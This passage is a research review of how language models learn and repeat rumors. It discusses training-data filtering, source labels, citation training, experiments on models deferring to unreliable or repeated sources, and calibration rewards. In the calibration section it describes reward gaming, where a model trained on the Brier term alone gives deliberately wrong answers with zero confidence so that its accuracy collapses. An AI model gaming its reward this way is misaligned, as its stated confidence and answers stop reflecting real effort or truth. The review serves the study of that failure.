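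The contents of a training corpus also depend on which sites allow crawlers. A site can ask particular crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organization that rates news sources. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay off the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

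The most relevant crawler for open models is Common Crawl's. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites barred it, compared with 3.1% of the misinformation sites. If it obeyed all of these requests, the sample would have fewer than three accessible reputable sites for every misinformation site, down from about five.

Some sites also refuse to send pages to a crawler that identifies itself, though reputable and misinformation sites differed less in this than in their robots.txt files. About a quarter of each group refused Anthropic's ClaudeBot, while 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused a second Anthropic crawler. Popularity did not fully explain the difference in robots.txt files, which remained among most sites of similar rank.

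Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training data or test any models. Older crawls still contain many pages from sites that now block crawlers, and publishers can license their articles to developers. If these sources don't replace the blocked text, training data may lose a larger share of corrections than of rumors, because many corrections appear in established outlets, while rumors also circulate on social media and on sites that rarely block crawlers.

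### Site ratings, duplicates and popularity

A developer could use credibility ratings to remove unreliable sites from the corpus. Olmo 3's blocklist doesn't test this approach because it targets spam and adult sites. Ratings should work best against sites that routinely publish falsehoods, such as the Pravda network. They are less useful for fresh rumors, because a rating covers a whole site and cannot separate true posts on X from false ones. Zubiaga and colleagues found that news organizations also repeat early rumors that later prove false. No published experiment seems to have trained matched models with and without low-rated sites and compared their assertion rates.

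Removing duplicates is more clearly relevant to viral text because it limits how often a model sees the same page. Olmo 3's developers removed exact copies, then near-copies, and finally any repeated passage of at least 500 bytes. Together these steps cut the number of web documents by 75%. But 500 bytes is roughly 80 English words, so the last step can miss a shorter post even if it appears on thousands of different pages.

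When several pages are nearly identical, the Olmo 3 developers keep the one with the most recent crawl date. If a news site adds a short correction to an article, the corrected version should therefore replace the original. A thoroughly rewritten article would no longer count as a near-copy, so both versions could remain. The developers chose their approach for efficiency and benchmark performance, and their report doesn't test whether it affects corrected claims.

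Developers have more often used popularity as a reason to include text than to remove it. To train GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In an open copy of this corpus, Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of websites supplied 75% of the documents and large news outlets dominated. The Olmo 3 report likewise cites evidence that pages with many copies tend to be slightly better.

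Xing and colleagues found that popular posts on X harmed a model's reasoning. This may not contradict the earlier finding, because a widely shared link to a long article is different from a widely liked joke. Neither finding shows that a popularity filter would make a model assert fewer rumors. Such a filter would also remove true viral posts, and the Vosoughi data contain many of those.

### Checking individual claims

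The most precise filter would check each claim and remove only the false ones. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this on finetuning examples, not on pretraining text. The researchers split the example answers into single claims, discarded the unsupported ones and rebuilt the answers from the rest. If an answer had no factual claims left, they replaced it with a refusal. One version of the filter compared claims with reference documents, and the other used signals inside the model.

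After training, the researchers measured the share of claims in new answers that had support, the number of claims per answer and how often the model refused. These measures are closer to an assertion rate than a general benchmark is. They also help show whether a model makes fewer false claims simply because it says less. The researchers concluded that the model's internal signals can improve factuality.

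Neither version of the filter would work well on a new rumor, because the answer wouldn't be in the reference documents or the model yet. Months later, a developer could compare the rumor with established facts, but checking every claim in trillions of tokens would be expensive.

The bushfire experiment suggests what a perfect claim filter could achieve, but the researchers already knew which 100 passages to replace, while a developer would have to find such passages first.

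### What filtering has done with other kinds of text

The best evidence that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without biology text that could be relevant to weapons. Their stronger filter removed the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. A milder version added a classifier to review some of the flagged documents, so that it removed fewer harmless ones.

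Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the targeted biology, with no measured loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted relearning the material during further training on up to 300 million tokens about it. The more selective filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training, since most documents required only a keyword search.

O'Brien and colleagues showed that developers can filter at scale, but their task was easier than filtering rumors. They removed a subject, including the true statements about it. If a developer did the same for a shooting, the model would know neither the rumor nor what happened. The filtered biology models could also use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering would not protect an assistant that finds a rumor through search.

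O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as using toxic language. Rumors could involve both. Removing the few documents that name a falsely accused man might be enough to keep a model from learning his name. But removing individual rumors would do little to prevent a general tendency to present unconfirmed reports as fact, because a model could pick that up from news on any subject.

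Research on toxic text suggests that removing bad examples can backfire. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on the same clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives average toxicity on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

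| Method | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Telling the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of the model's internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Without any of these methods, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text, but with them it was less toxic. It was also better at recognizing toxic text, and its internal activity separated toxic from harmless text more clearly. The benefit for steering peaked at about 10% 4chan text and shrank at higher shares.

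*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) also found that filtering out toxic text made models slightly worse at recognizing it. One filter that removed about 9% of the documents reduced toxic output by 18% and recognition of toxic text by only 1%. The argument for keeping bad text therefore depends mainly on how well later training can use it.

This may not carry over to rumors. Li and colleagues leave open whether other unwanted features behave like toxicity, and falsehood can be harder to recognize. A model can usually learn to recognize an insult from the words alone, but a sentence naming the wrong suspect can look exactly like one naming the right suspect. To recognize the rumor, the model would need to see it alongside a correction or some other sign of its status.

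### What a strict rumor filter would lose

Fact-checks repeat the claims they correct, so a filter that matches a rumor's wording would remove them too. A model trained on neither the rumor nor its fact-checks could not tell a user that the claim was an old hoax or explain what was wrong with it. It might also be easier to persuade when a user repeats the rumor. If fact-checks in the training data improve answers as much as Wack and other researchers believe, removing them could make answers considerably worse.

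A filter could instead remove every claim that was unconfirmed at the time of writing. In the collection by Zubiaga and colleagues, that would delete 159 conversations about rumors that proved true, 68 about rumors that proved false, and 103 about rumors that were never resolved. The model would also lose examples of how careful writers describe a claim before the facts are clear.

Another problem is that the people deciding what to remove disagree. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings they used depend on human judgment. Gururangan and colleagues point out that readers are more likely to trust news that matches their own politics. Even Community Notes that raters have approved often lose that approval later. For claims that remain disputed, a strict filter would build one group's judgment into the model and leave no trace of the disagreement.

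Developers can filter rumors using information that readers lacked in a rumor's first hours. Olmo 3's web data ended in December 2024, and the model's technical report appeared a year later. By then, many rumors in the data had been confirmed or debunked. A filter that used those findings could remove confident posts about the 68 false rumors and keep the fact-checks and the posts about the 159 true ones, but it would have no basis for choosing a side on the other 103.

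## Does telling a model where a text came from help?

In small experiments, models trained on text that named its sources have learned which of two sources to follow. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether source labels make a model less likely to state rumors as fact, or better calibrated about them. Naming sources in the prompt isn't a reliable fix. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models that could identify the better sources often repeated claims from the worse ones anyway.

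Developers can label pages by source instead of filtering them out. This lets them keep both an anonymous post and an edited news report and tell the model which is which. In standard pretraining, developers usually strip out the web address, author and date, so the model has to infer the source from the style of the text.

### What a label can change

In a hypothetical corpus of 100 documents about a debunked rumor, 90 are forum posts that repeat it and 10 are news articles, of which 8 deny it and 2 repeat it. A model that matches this text without source labels gives the rumor a probability of 92%. If each document starts with its web address, the model can instead learn to give the rumor a probability of 100% after a forum's address and 20% after a news site's.

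These figures still describe what each kind of site would write, not whether the rumor is true. When a user asks about the rumor without mentioning a site, the model could give the average, which is still 92%. To do better, it would have to learn that news sites are more reliable and apply this to questions that don't mention a site.

### Can a model learn which source is reliable?

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) includes an early test of this, though the paper is mainly about whether models could recognize that someone is testing them. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave different accounts of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. An outlet's reliability was the share of these descriptions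 that agreed with it.

For the other 20 chatbots, the training data contained only the two conflicting reports. The researchers trained GPT-3, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and then asked it what these chatbots did.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had learned to follow the better outlet even on chatbots for which it had seen no independent evidence. The figures don't show whether it was well calibrated. If an outlet is right 75% of the time, a well-calibrated model should give its version a probability of about 75%, but a model that always gives the more likely answer will repeat that version every time. The test also only required the model to recall a description. When the researchers tried to get models to act on the more reliable outlet's descriptions, the early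 results were inconclusive.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether a model that has learned which source is reliable will later absorb more of what that source writes. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about each alias. Every definition began with a tag, which was one random string if the definition fit the answers and another if it didn't.

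The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was right. When they asked about the new aliases, the model used definitions with the reliable tag more than those with the unreliable one. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs. It grew with more consistent tags and larger models, and first became noticeable at one billion parameters.

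In the most direct test, the effect disappeared if the person's name did not come last in the definition. The model also did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

These experiments are early demonstrations with invented facts, in which a source counted as reliable if it agreed with other training text. That definition may not suit rumors. On the web, most of the other text about a fresh rumor may repeat it, so an outlet that ran the rumor would look reliable and one that denied it would look unreliable. Learning from agreement should work better for rumors that later coverage has settled, if there is enough of that coverage to outweigh the early posts.

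### Putting web addresses before documents

Adding web addresses is practical on a large scale because crawlers already record them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document and trained the model to predict only the document. They left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work on ordinary prompts. Without this stage, the model averaged only 50.3% on ten standard tests when the prompts had no addresses, compared with 55.7% for a normally trained model.

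With the final stage included, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after 160 billion tokens. A normally trained model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so including the addresses reduced the training text needed by a third. The researchers found gains at sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, but they trained each model only once.

Users could also steer the model by putting a web address in the prompt. On a test of commonsense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with 4chan's address and 60.9% with a trivia site's address. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model several times less likely to produce toxic text. In principle, an assistant could use this method to answer a question about a shooting as a careful news site would, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

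Their tests covered general knowledge, reasoning and toxicity, but not rumors or calibration. The closest was TruthfulQA, the collection of common misconceptions, where the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. Training a normal model on more text raised its score to 37.8%, so the gain may have little to do with knowing the source. TruthfulQA is also a poor test for newly learned falsehoods, as earlier experiments showed.

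It isn't clear why the addresses help. Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address with its own random string, and the average score stayed at 56.7%. The model therefore didn't need names like "Wikipedia", only a way to tell which documents came from the same site. The researchers suggest that it may learn to give more weight to useful groups of documents. It may instead just organize the text better, without learning anything about each group's quality. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect fewer rumors in its answers.

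A follow-up found narrower benefits. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with a URL before 90% of the text throughout training. When the prompt included five worked examples, the model trained with URLs averaged 47.8% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for the normal model. Without the examples, the scores were nearly equal, at 46.9% and 46.7%. Most people who ask an assistant about a rumor write a short question with no examples, so they may see little of this benefit.

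Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from Gao's method, which leaves out the addresses only at the end of training. They used different training text and a different evaluation system, either of which might explain the discrepancy. They also tried labeling each document with a quality score from 0 to 5, which neither sped up training nor improved the model's average evaluation score. The label rated educational value, so one for factual reliability could work differently. A program had also calculated the label from the text alone, so the model may have been able to infer most of that information without it.

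### Tracing an answer back to its source

A model could also learn to cite the training document behind its answer. Users could then see that a claim came from an anonymous post, even if training had not made the model more cautious about it.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from parts of the surnames it mentioned. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the documents, then used examples from only half the documents to teach it to answer questions and give the identifier. On questions about the other half, it answered 88.8% correctly, and its first choice of document was correct for 47.3% of those correct answers.

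The model learned to cite documents when an identifier followed every sentence, but this increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Including the identifier only once, at the start or end of each document, worked poorly. A single identifier at the end was enough if the model wrote out the rest of the document before citing it, but this made answers slower and more expensive. The model also needed to see each document several times with its sentences in different orders.

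*Cite Pretrain* (2025) extends the idea by adding new training text that links facts to their sources, including text that combines several documents. This adds about 1.5 billion tokens to training but requires no extra input when the model answers. A system that retrieves documents for each question needs about 130 times as much input.

Rumors would be harder to trace than the facts in the biography experiment, each of which appeared in only one document. A viral claim may appear in thousands, and citing one of them would not show where the claim began or whether anyone had confirmed it. Khalifa and colleagues suggest reducing the drawbacks by training models to cite only sources that developers already consider reliable, such as Wikipedia, but this would leave the anonymous posts without identifiers.

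Other tools trace answers to training data without changing how the model trains. Influence functions estimate how much an answer would change if a given training document had more or less weight. OLMoTrace, a tool for the Allen Institute's open models, searches the training data for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the claim from that passage, but not that it did. The search can also miss a rumor that the model has rephrased. Both approaches require access to the training data, which commercial developers rarely give.

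### Do models use the sources they are shown?

Assistants that search the web already receive the address of each page, so telling them where a text came from requires no special training. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined whether models take the source into account, using documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. The documents imitated sources ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica to 4chan and fan fiction, and each came with a matching web address. Because the subjects did not exist, a model could get the requested fact only from the documents.

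In the simplest task, the model was given 15 irrelevant pages and one dubious document that contained the answer. The prompt told the model to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if it had no better source. In the second task, a reliable document gave one number and a dubious document gave a slightly different one. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary without using anything from the dubious document. The table gives error rates when the dubious document was a 4chan post and, in the last two tasks, the reliable one was in the style of The New York Times.

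| Model | Used the post when it was the only source | Failed to give the newspaper's number | Let the post influence a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 24.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 13.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 3.0% | 54.3% |

Every model had an error rate above 35% on the simplest task, and most error rates were close to 100%. Yet when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked them separately, all of the models could identify the better sources. The low error rates in the second column also suggest that the models distinguished between better and worse sources, at least when they had a better one. In the first hours of a rumor there may be no better source, so the simplest task is the most relevant one here.

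Models could also fail to act on their own warnings. While planning a summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a fan fiction story was creative writing and not a factual source. Its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman think standard pretraining is part of the cause, since it mixes documents without identifying their sources and rarely shows a model several accounts of the same subject together.

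The test scored answers more strictly than a user might. When two documents disagreed, it counted refusals and answers that gave both numbers as errors, although the best answer about an unsettled rumor often reports both versions and who gave them. In one version of the test, the researchers inserted conflicting details, such as the color of somebody's shirt, into real news articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24% of the time on that version, mostly by answering "I don't know". The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and some treated the synthetic documents as possibly fictional.

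### Repetition can outweigh the source

Virality is a particular problem for models that read several documents at once. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or organization. They measured the probability each model gave to each table's answer, first without sources and then with a source for each table, and took the change as the effect of the sources.

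Eleven of the 13 models favored government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, and across all the models government ranked first. Models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Most models rarely answered that the question could not be answered, even though nothing in the tables settled it. OLMo-2 32B gave that option a probability of 0.2%, with or without sources. Qwen2.5 14B gave it the highest probability when the tables had sources, at 55.9%.

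The researchers then paired a government agency's version with a conflicting version from social media users, which appeared more than once. They varied the number of users and the number of copies separately.

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
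| Two users, named above a single table | 6.2 |

Showing the social media table twice made all 13 models prefer it, even when both copies came from the same user. Naming a second user without repeating the table had much less effect, and the models still favored the government's version. They responded mostly to the repeated text rather than to the number of users sharing it.

Agreement among many weak sources can outweigh a strong one, but only if they did not get the claim from each other. Suppose an agency is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a typical user is right 60% of the time, with both answers equally likely beforehand. If one user contradicts the agency, the odds that the user is right are (0.6 / 0.4) / (0.8 / 0.2) = 0.375, which is a 27% chance. A second user who checked independently and agrees with the first raises the chance to 36%, and four independent users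 who agree raise it to 56%. If the other three copied the first, it stays at 27%.

Viral rumors often fail this condition because many of the articles that repeat them lead back to a single post, as Silverman found. An assistant whose search returns ten of these articles and one denial could rank the sources correctly and still repeat the rumor.

Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. This training, combined with an instruction to consider the sources, reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government sources were set against social media. The training examples included only newspapers and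 private individuals, so the improvement extended to new kinds of sources. They tested the method only on identical tables and don't know whether it would work on realistic search results.

### Results on newer models

Newer models don't seem to weigh news outlets much better than older ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then asked again after telling each model that a news site had given a different figure. They used 132 real sites whose reliability and popularity varied independently.

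A model that uses source reliability should change its answer more when a more reliable site contradicts it. In matched comparisons, this happened only 51% to 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, which suggests that it relied on information from its training data, and that would not help with more recent events.

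The two experiments compared different things, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. A model may distinguish a government agency from an anonymous account by the type of name alone, but to distinguish two news sites it has to know their records. The models did know something about those records. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each site before answering, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the professional ones. Rating the site first also raised the correlation between reliability and the size of the change to about 0.09. The size of the change correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings, so they used their judgments only partly.

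Telling a model how often a source is right helps some models and not others. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and stated the source's reliability in the prompt. Gemma followed the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when told the source was right 20% of the time, and 58.6% of the time when told it was right 90% of the time. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT's rate hardly changed, from 7.4% to 9.6%, and Qwen's stayed between 26% and 28% at every stated reliability. Following a source that is right 90% of the time may be sensible, so the high rates aren't necessarily failures. Qwen's lack of response is harder to defend, because a source that is usually wrong had about as much influence as one that is usually right.

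Precise-looking figures can also make a weak source seem credible. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models criticized claims with faulty statistics when shown each claim alone. When the same claim appeared among four sources, they chose its source as the most credible 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% when the claim gave minimal statistical detail. The figure in a rumor that 183 people were arrested for arson might have the same effect, although the experiment used business and public health claims.

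The most recent evidence concerns which pages assistants cite. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested three Claude models and three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra. With no information about the user, Claude Opus 5.5 cited at least one misinformation or conspiracy article in 24% of its answers, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 6%. When the assistant's memory recorded that the user distrusted mainstream media, the rate for Opus 5.5 rose to 54%. The rate for Fable 5.1 rose to 20%, but that increase was not statistically significant. The OpenAI models never cited such articles in either condition, so an assistant can search the web without citing them. Because an assistant may cite an article to reject it, these figures don't measure how often assistants assert false claims.

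### When a label misleads

Labels are useful only if they are accurate, and some are easier to forge than others. The viral post about the Toronto banker, for example, falsely credited Fox News. A crawler would have recorded that the post came from X, so a label based on the web address would still have been correct. An assistant that reads only the text does not have the address to check the credit against. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, warns that people could exploit a news brand's identity to make dubious content look credible.

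Even an accurate address can mislead a model if an unreliable site has a reputable-sounding name. Gao and colleagues improved their model's answers with invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com, so a name can influence a model that has never seen the site. Replacing addresses with their random strings during training might prevent this, because a hoax site would gain nothing from its name. The model would then have to judge each site by its content, but users could no longer steer it with a familiar address.

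Reliable outlets also repeat rumors, and a model that has learned to follow them may absorb their mistakes more readily. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar effect when they made their tags less consistent: the model absorbed occasional false definitions from a usually reliable tag more than occasional true ones from the unreliable tag. Relying on the source is reasonable when nothing else is known about a claim, but it would make a false report from a respected newspaper more damaging than the same report from an unknown account.

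A site's rating also doesn't show whether the site is more reliable on some subjects than on others. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that a medical site deserves more weight on drugs than on films, but nobody has such ratings for large numbers of sites and subjects. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) likewise treats the failure to distinguish between subjects as a central weakness of global ratings. Longer descriptions of an outlet's record could convey more than a score. However, when *MEDIAREF* (2026) had models write such background checks, the checks were usually clear and relevant but less often informative or easy to verify.

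A web address also leaves out when a page was written. A newspaper's first report and its correction two days later come from the same site, so the address alone gives a model no basis for favoring the correction. Adding the date would at least distinguish the two. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that trained models with timestamps, though not to deal with rumors. Before any later report exists, a label can at most help the model attribute the claim correctly.

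## Does training a model to express uncertainty help with unconfirmed events?

Training can make a model's stated confidence much more accurate on questions with known answers, but there is little evidence that it helps with rumors. The main experiments used trivia, science and mathematics questions, and they depend on an answer key, which doesn't exist for an unsettled event. A model trained to express low confidence in facts it has barely learned might still express high confidence in a rumor that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

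### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always the better strategy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but an answer with invented details may still score higher. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, which favors the ones that guess. Under this grading, an assistant asked on the first evening who shot Charlie Kirk would score better on average by naming someone than by saying it didn't know.

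The paper proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If an answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

If a model's confidence is c and the threshold is t, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t). "I don't know" scores zero, so answering is better only if this expected score is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold.

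The table applies the rule to a rumor with a 70% chance of being true.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for asserting the rumor | Expected score for denying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | −6.0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, asserting the rumor has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0. Denying it scores even lower, so the model should do neither. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so asserting the rumor is the best choice on them.

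The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Naming the wrong man as a murderer is worse than announcing a secret concert that never takes place, so an assistant should need more confidence before it names a suspect. The rule also gives zero to both a bare "I don't know" and a useful account of what the police have and haven't confirmed. The paper acknowledges that right, wrong and "I don't know" are not the only possible kinds of answer.

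### Do models adjust when they know the scoring rule?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the same work. To try to reduce errors, they also had each model answer twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if it judged them inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty.

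| Model | Correct, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check prevented more wrong answers than right ones, but using it would lower every model's rank on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

Telling the models how their answers would be scored helped even without the check. In one condition, the instructions gave half a point for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors. Scored with that penalty, GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models did not adjust enough when the instructions gave 0.75 or 0.9 points for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points. Without the check, all four had negative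 scores on the penalty scale, so they would have done better by always abstaining. The experiment used 2025 models and changed only their instructions, not their training.

### A reward for the right probability

A developer can also train a model to state how likely its answer is to be right. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual score for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing in the same way as a benchmark. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to this score and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, answers it, and then states a confidence q. With y equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward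 is

R = y − (q − y)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected value of the squared term is (p − q)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)²

The best confidence to state is q = p, because any other value makes the subtracted square positive. The reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. A model therefore cannot increase its reward by giving a worse answer to make its confidence more accurate.

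For the rumor with a 70% chance of being true, asserting it earns 0.49 on average with 70% confidence and 0.40 with 100% confidence. Denying it with 30% confidence earns 0.09.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that combining the threshold rule over many thresholds produces rewards like that of Damani and colleagues. Suppose a model is given the same question under every threshold t from 0 to 1 and answers whenever t is below its stated confidence q. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which matches the reward of Damani and colleagues. Stating 70% confidence therefore amounts to saying that the claim is good enough for any purpose that requires less than 70% certainty.

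The balance between the correctness reward and the Brier term matters. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, on the Brier term alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four of their datasets. A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Keeping the correctness reward but doubling the weight of the Brier term can cause the same problem. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its best expected reward is then p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of zero, which is therefore better than trying a question the model would probably get wrong. With this weighting, accuracy again fell almost to zero on a set of difficult maths problems, but it hardly changed on two other datasets. On the fourth, it fell from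 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones.

The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The grader marked this wrong, which was fair because the questions had answers. For a rumor that nobody has confirmed or refuted, "Unknown" might be the right answer, but this kind of grader would still mark it wrong.

### What calibration training achieves

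Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they replaced one or both of those paragraphs with irrelevant ones. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets of trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
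|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, it cut the error to 0.21, less than half of what ordinary reinforcement learning produced, but stated confidence still missed actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. It also improved discrimination, meaning that confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, so the model was not just lowering all its confidence figures. The model still sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. If it did the same after a shooting, it might confidently name one man as the gunman to one user and a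 different man to another.

The calibration reward produced most of the gain. Just prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

Of these experiments, the HotpotQA training most resembles the first hours of a rumor, because the model had to detect that the evidence it needed was missing. The resemblance is limited because, unlike viral posts, the irrelevant paragraphs did not confidently state a wrong answer.

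Newer methods refine the reward but still score the model against known answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a model answer each question many times and sets its target confidence according to how often it was right. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes another test of how well a Brier reward transfers to new subjects. A model trained on trivia with that reward alone had a calibration error of 0.157 on trivia and 0.333 on school mathematics.

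### Abstaining and hedging

Researchers have also trained models to abstain, or to sound less certain when they are likely to be wrong. Damani and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues in which one model answers and another plays the listener. The reward depends on how confident the answer seems to the listener, so the training affects wording as well as numerical confidence. Damani and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a test of unanswerable questions, on which training models to reason often made them worse at abstaining.

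A user who gets a refusal doesn't learn which accounts are plausible. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". They call a model calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated predictions about related questions. This definition suits rumors well because it covers answers that give several accounts and the likelihood of each.

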